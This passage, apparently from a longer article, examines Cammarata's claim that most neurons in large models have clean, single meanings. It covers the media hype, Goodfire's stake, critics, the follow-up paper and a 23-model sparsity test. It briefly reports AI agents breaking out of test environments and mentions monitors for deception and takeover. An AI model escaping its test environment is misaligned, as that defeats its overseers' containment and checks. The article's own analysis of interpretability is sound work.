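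Other researchers have been trying to solve the same problem. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the lack of a stated threshold among the reasons the field moved away from reading neurons directly. The paper takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit, but it points out three advantages of neurons that the field gave up: there is no second model in between, researchers can remove the neurons to test what they do, and others can repeat the reading on another model of the same design and compare the results. Researchers get these advantages only if they fix the threshold and state it.

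### Praise and headlines

Ball, whom thezvi identifies as working at OpenAI, wrote that the essay's publication might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history" and hoped making AI safe could now become a normal science. Evžen Wybitul said half the posts he saw came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability who welcomed the essay as a kind of second coming, while the other half came from interpretability researchers who said it was fine.

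The press then quoted Roon's sentence without its context. The Economist attributed it to an anonymous OpenAI employee. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributed it to "one researcher", which a reader could reasonably take to mean a specialist in the subject.

The magazine's headline promised an "explosive claim that's upended the AI world", though its article gave the critics ample space. The Economist was the most restrained and called the work a mere glimmer of light amid the gloom. In Spain, Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* said in its headline that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but said further down that he offers an ambitious hypothesis and no definitive proof. Xataka also translated "clean" in the essay's title as "transparent", which makes the claim considerably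 stronger, because a network with tidy neurons may still be far too complicated to understand. In Romania, Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* linked the theory in its headline to fears that AI could destroy humanity.

The essay's timing probably helped. It appeared after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and Newsroom America's summary describes an industry eager for better ways to watch its technology. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

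He labelled the essay "a working hypothesis", and in its last step he suggests, as a highly speculative idea, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs. But he gave it a much more confident title, which readers remembered better than the label. The summary beneath the title says that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", but he had not yet published the evidence for models of that size.

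Ball's newsletter is more careful than his post. He tells policy readers early on that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means. He also quotes Olah's warning that much of what goes on in neural networks may turn out to be unobservable "dark matter".

### Goodfire's interest

Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand neural networks. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong amount. Goodfire says it wants people to be able to debug and design AI like written software. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would work inside OpenAI.

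The essay is more than an advertisement, because it undercuts methods that Goodfire used to promote. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an undated podcast summary from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussing breakthroughs in "resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* also presents sparse autoencoders and transcoders as the field's current tools. If Cammarata is right, much of that effort went into untangling something that wasn't tangled, which few companies would choose to say about their own earlier methods. But either way, Goodfire tells customers that the inside of a model is understandable and that Goodfire can help.

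### What the critics objected to

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. The essay lends some support to this criticism. Cammarata writes that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because to the network they are similar. That may be a sensible way to describe how networks learn, but it also means that a neuron one researcher calls polysemantic can be relabeled as clean without any new discovery about it.

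The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a company wants a monitor that raises an alarm when a model is processing something about explosives, and it finds a neuron for explosives that also responds to offshoots such as fireworks and quarrying. Cammarata could fairly call the neuron clean, but a monitor based on it would raise false alarms about harmless subjects such as a village fireworks display.

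Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems an unfair description of the experiments on InceptionV1, where Cammarata trained new networks and could have been proved wrong. The word fits the figures on language models better, because they came from preliminary audits that had no outside review and used a standard Cammarata admits is movable.

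Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is at least as hard to check as Cammarata's, since there is no agreed unit of understanding. The two figures are compatible because Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's workings anyone can explain.

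Barez and colleagues, in a survey published a month after the essay, still describe individual neurons as "often polysemantic". They also expect researchers to back up a neuron's label by intervening on the neuron, not just by showing which photographs activate it.

### The revision and the companion paper

According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an article on a news aggregator, Cammarata revised the text on 30 October, after publication, to clarify that neuron 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a meaningful concession, because the original passage called it a V-shape neuron, "not a cat and car neuron". If the neuron detected only the shape, a plain V drawn on paper should activate it about as well as a cat's face does. If it responds more to cats and cars than to other things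 with the same outline, the old description was incomplete but not exactly wrong.

On 10 November, Curt Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Its labels are much more precise than "V shape". For example, one neuron activates on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality, as in the slogans of the Occupy movement. The researchers report that such descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will activate.

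Predicting activations is the kind of test critics had asked for, but how impressive 95% is depends on how many of the test examples activated the neuron. If a neuron is active on one token in a hundred, always guessing "inactive" will be right 99% of the time. The 95% figure means much more if about half of the examples activated the neuron.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, summarises another of the paper's experiments. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few of the groups for each token. At every layer and for every token, the Goodfire researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

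If a few hundred neurons per layer account for most of the computation on a token, neurons become more practical to study, because someone who wants to explain the output has far fewer of them to examine. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a small number of polysemantic neurons could also account for most of the computation.

The finding also wasn't entirely new. In January, nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. Their title is more modest than Cammarata's, and the paper did not get comparable newspaper coverage.

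### A test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. On 28 November, researchers writing under the pseudonym inneratom-ai published a similar test on 23 open models of very different sizes. They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token.

In all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

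| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The group also re-examined the model Goodfire had tested. Goodfire had left one expert alone because it is always switched on. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%.

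These results are preliminary. The group is pseudonymous, this was its first post on the forum LessWrong, and it asks Goodfire to point out mistakes. The post's title also claims too much. A model might need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each has a clear role, so the test doesn't contradict the claim about neuron poles. It does suggest that following a single token gets harder as models grow, even if the neurons get easier to name. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next, in a study of labels.

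### What a list of labels leaves out

Ball begins by imagining that researchers have solved interpretability. They could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and watch it at work with something close to a perfect brain scan. Then he introduces Cammarata's good news. A policy reader could easily connect the two, though Ball doesn't say that one follows from the other. Even if every figure in the essay is correct, a list of labelled neurons wouldn't let researchers do either of the things Ball imagines.

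A label describes what activates a neuron, but an auditor needs to know what the network does when that neuron is active together with thousands of others. For example, the network can't tell a cat from a car with the V-shape neuron alone. It has to combine the V shape with other information, perhaps fur in one case and headlights in the other. Nanda told The Economist that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, tiny by today's standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most of those pairs surely don't matter, and the weights help show which ones do, but nobody can tell from the labels alone.

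Unlabelled neurons also matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2 to 4% of those would be 40,000 to 80,000. The count does not include attention.

Cammarata's partial answer is that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each word makes the next one easier. He thinks "deception" is probably too crude a category, and that the behaviour depends on smaller building blocks that people will recognise only once they have mapped the parts of the network around them. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for the part that causes concern, especially if AI agents do most of the reading.

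This is a reasonable research plan, and the labels would be a useful start. But a crossword normally has one solution, which its setter knows. A set of labels can fit together well and still be incomplete, as happened when successive teams explained the tiny networks trained on group operations. If AI agents write millions of labels and use each one to help with the next, an early mistake could spread far before anyone notices it.
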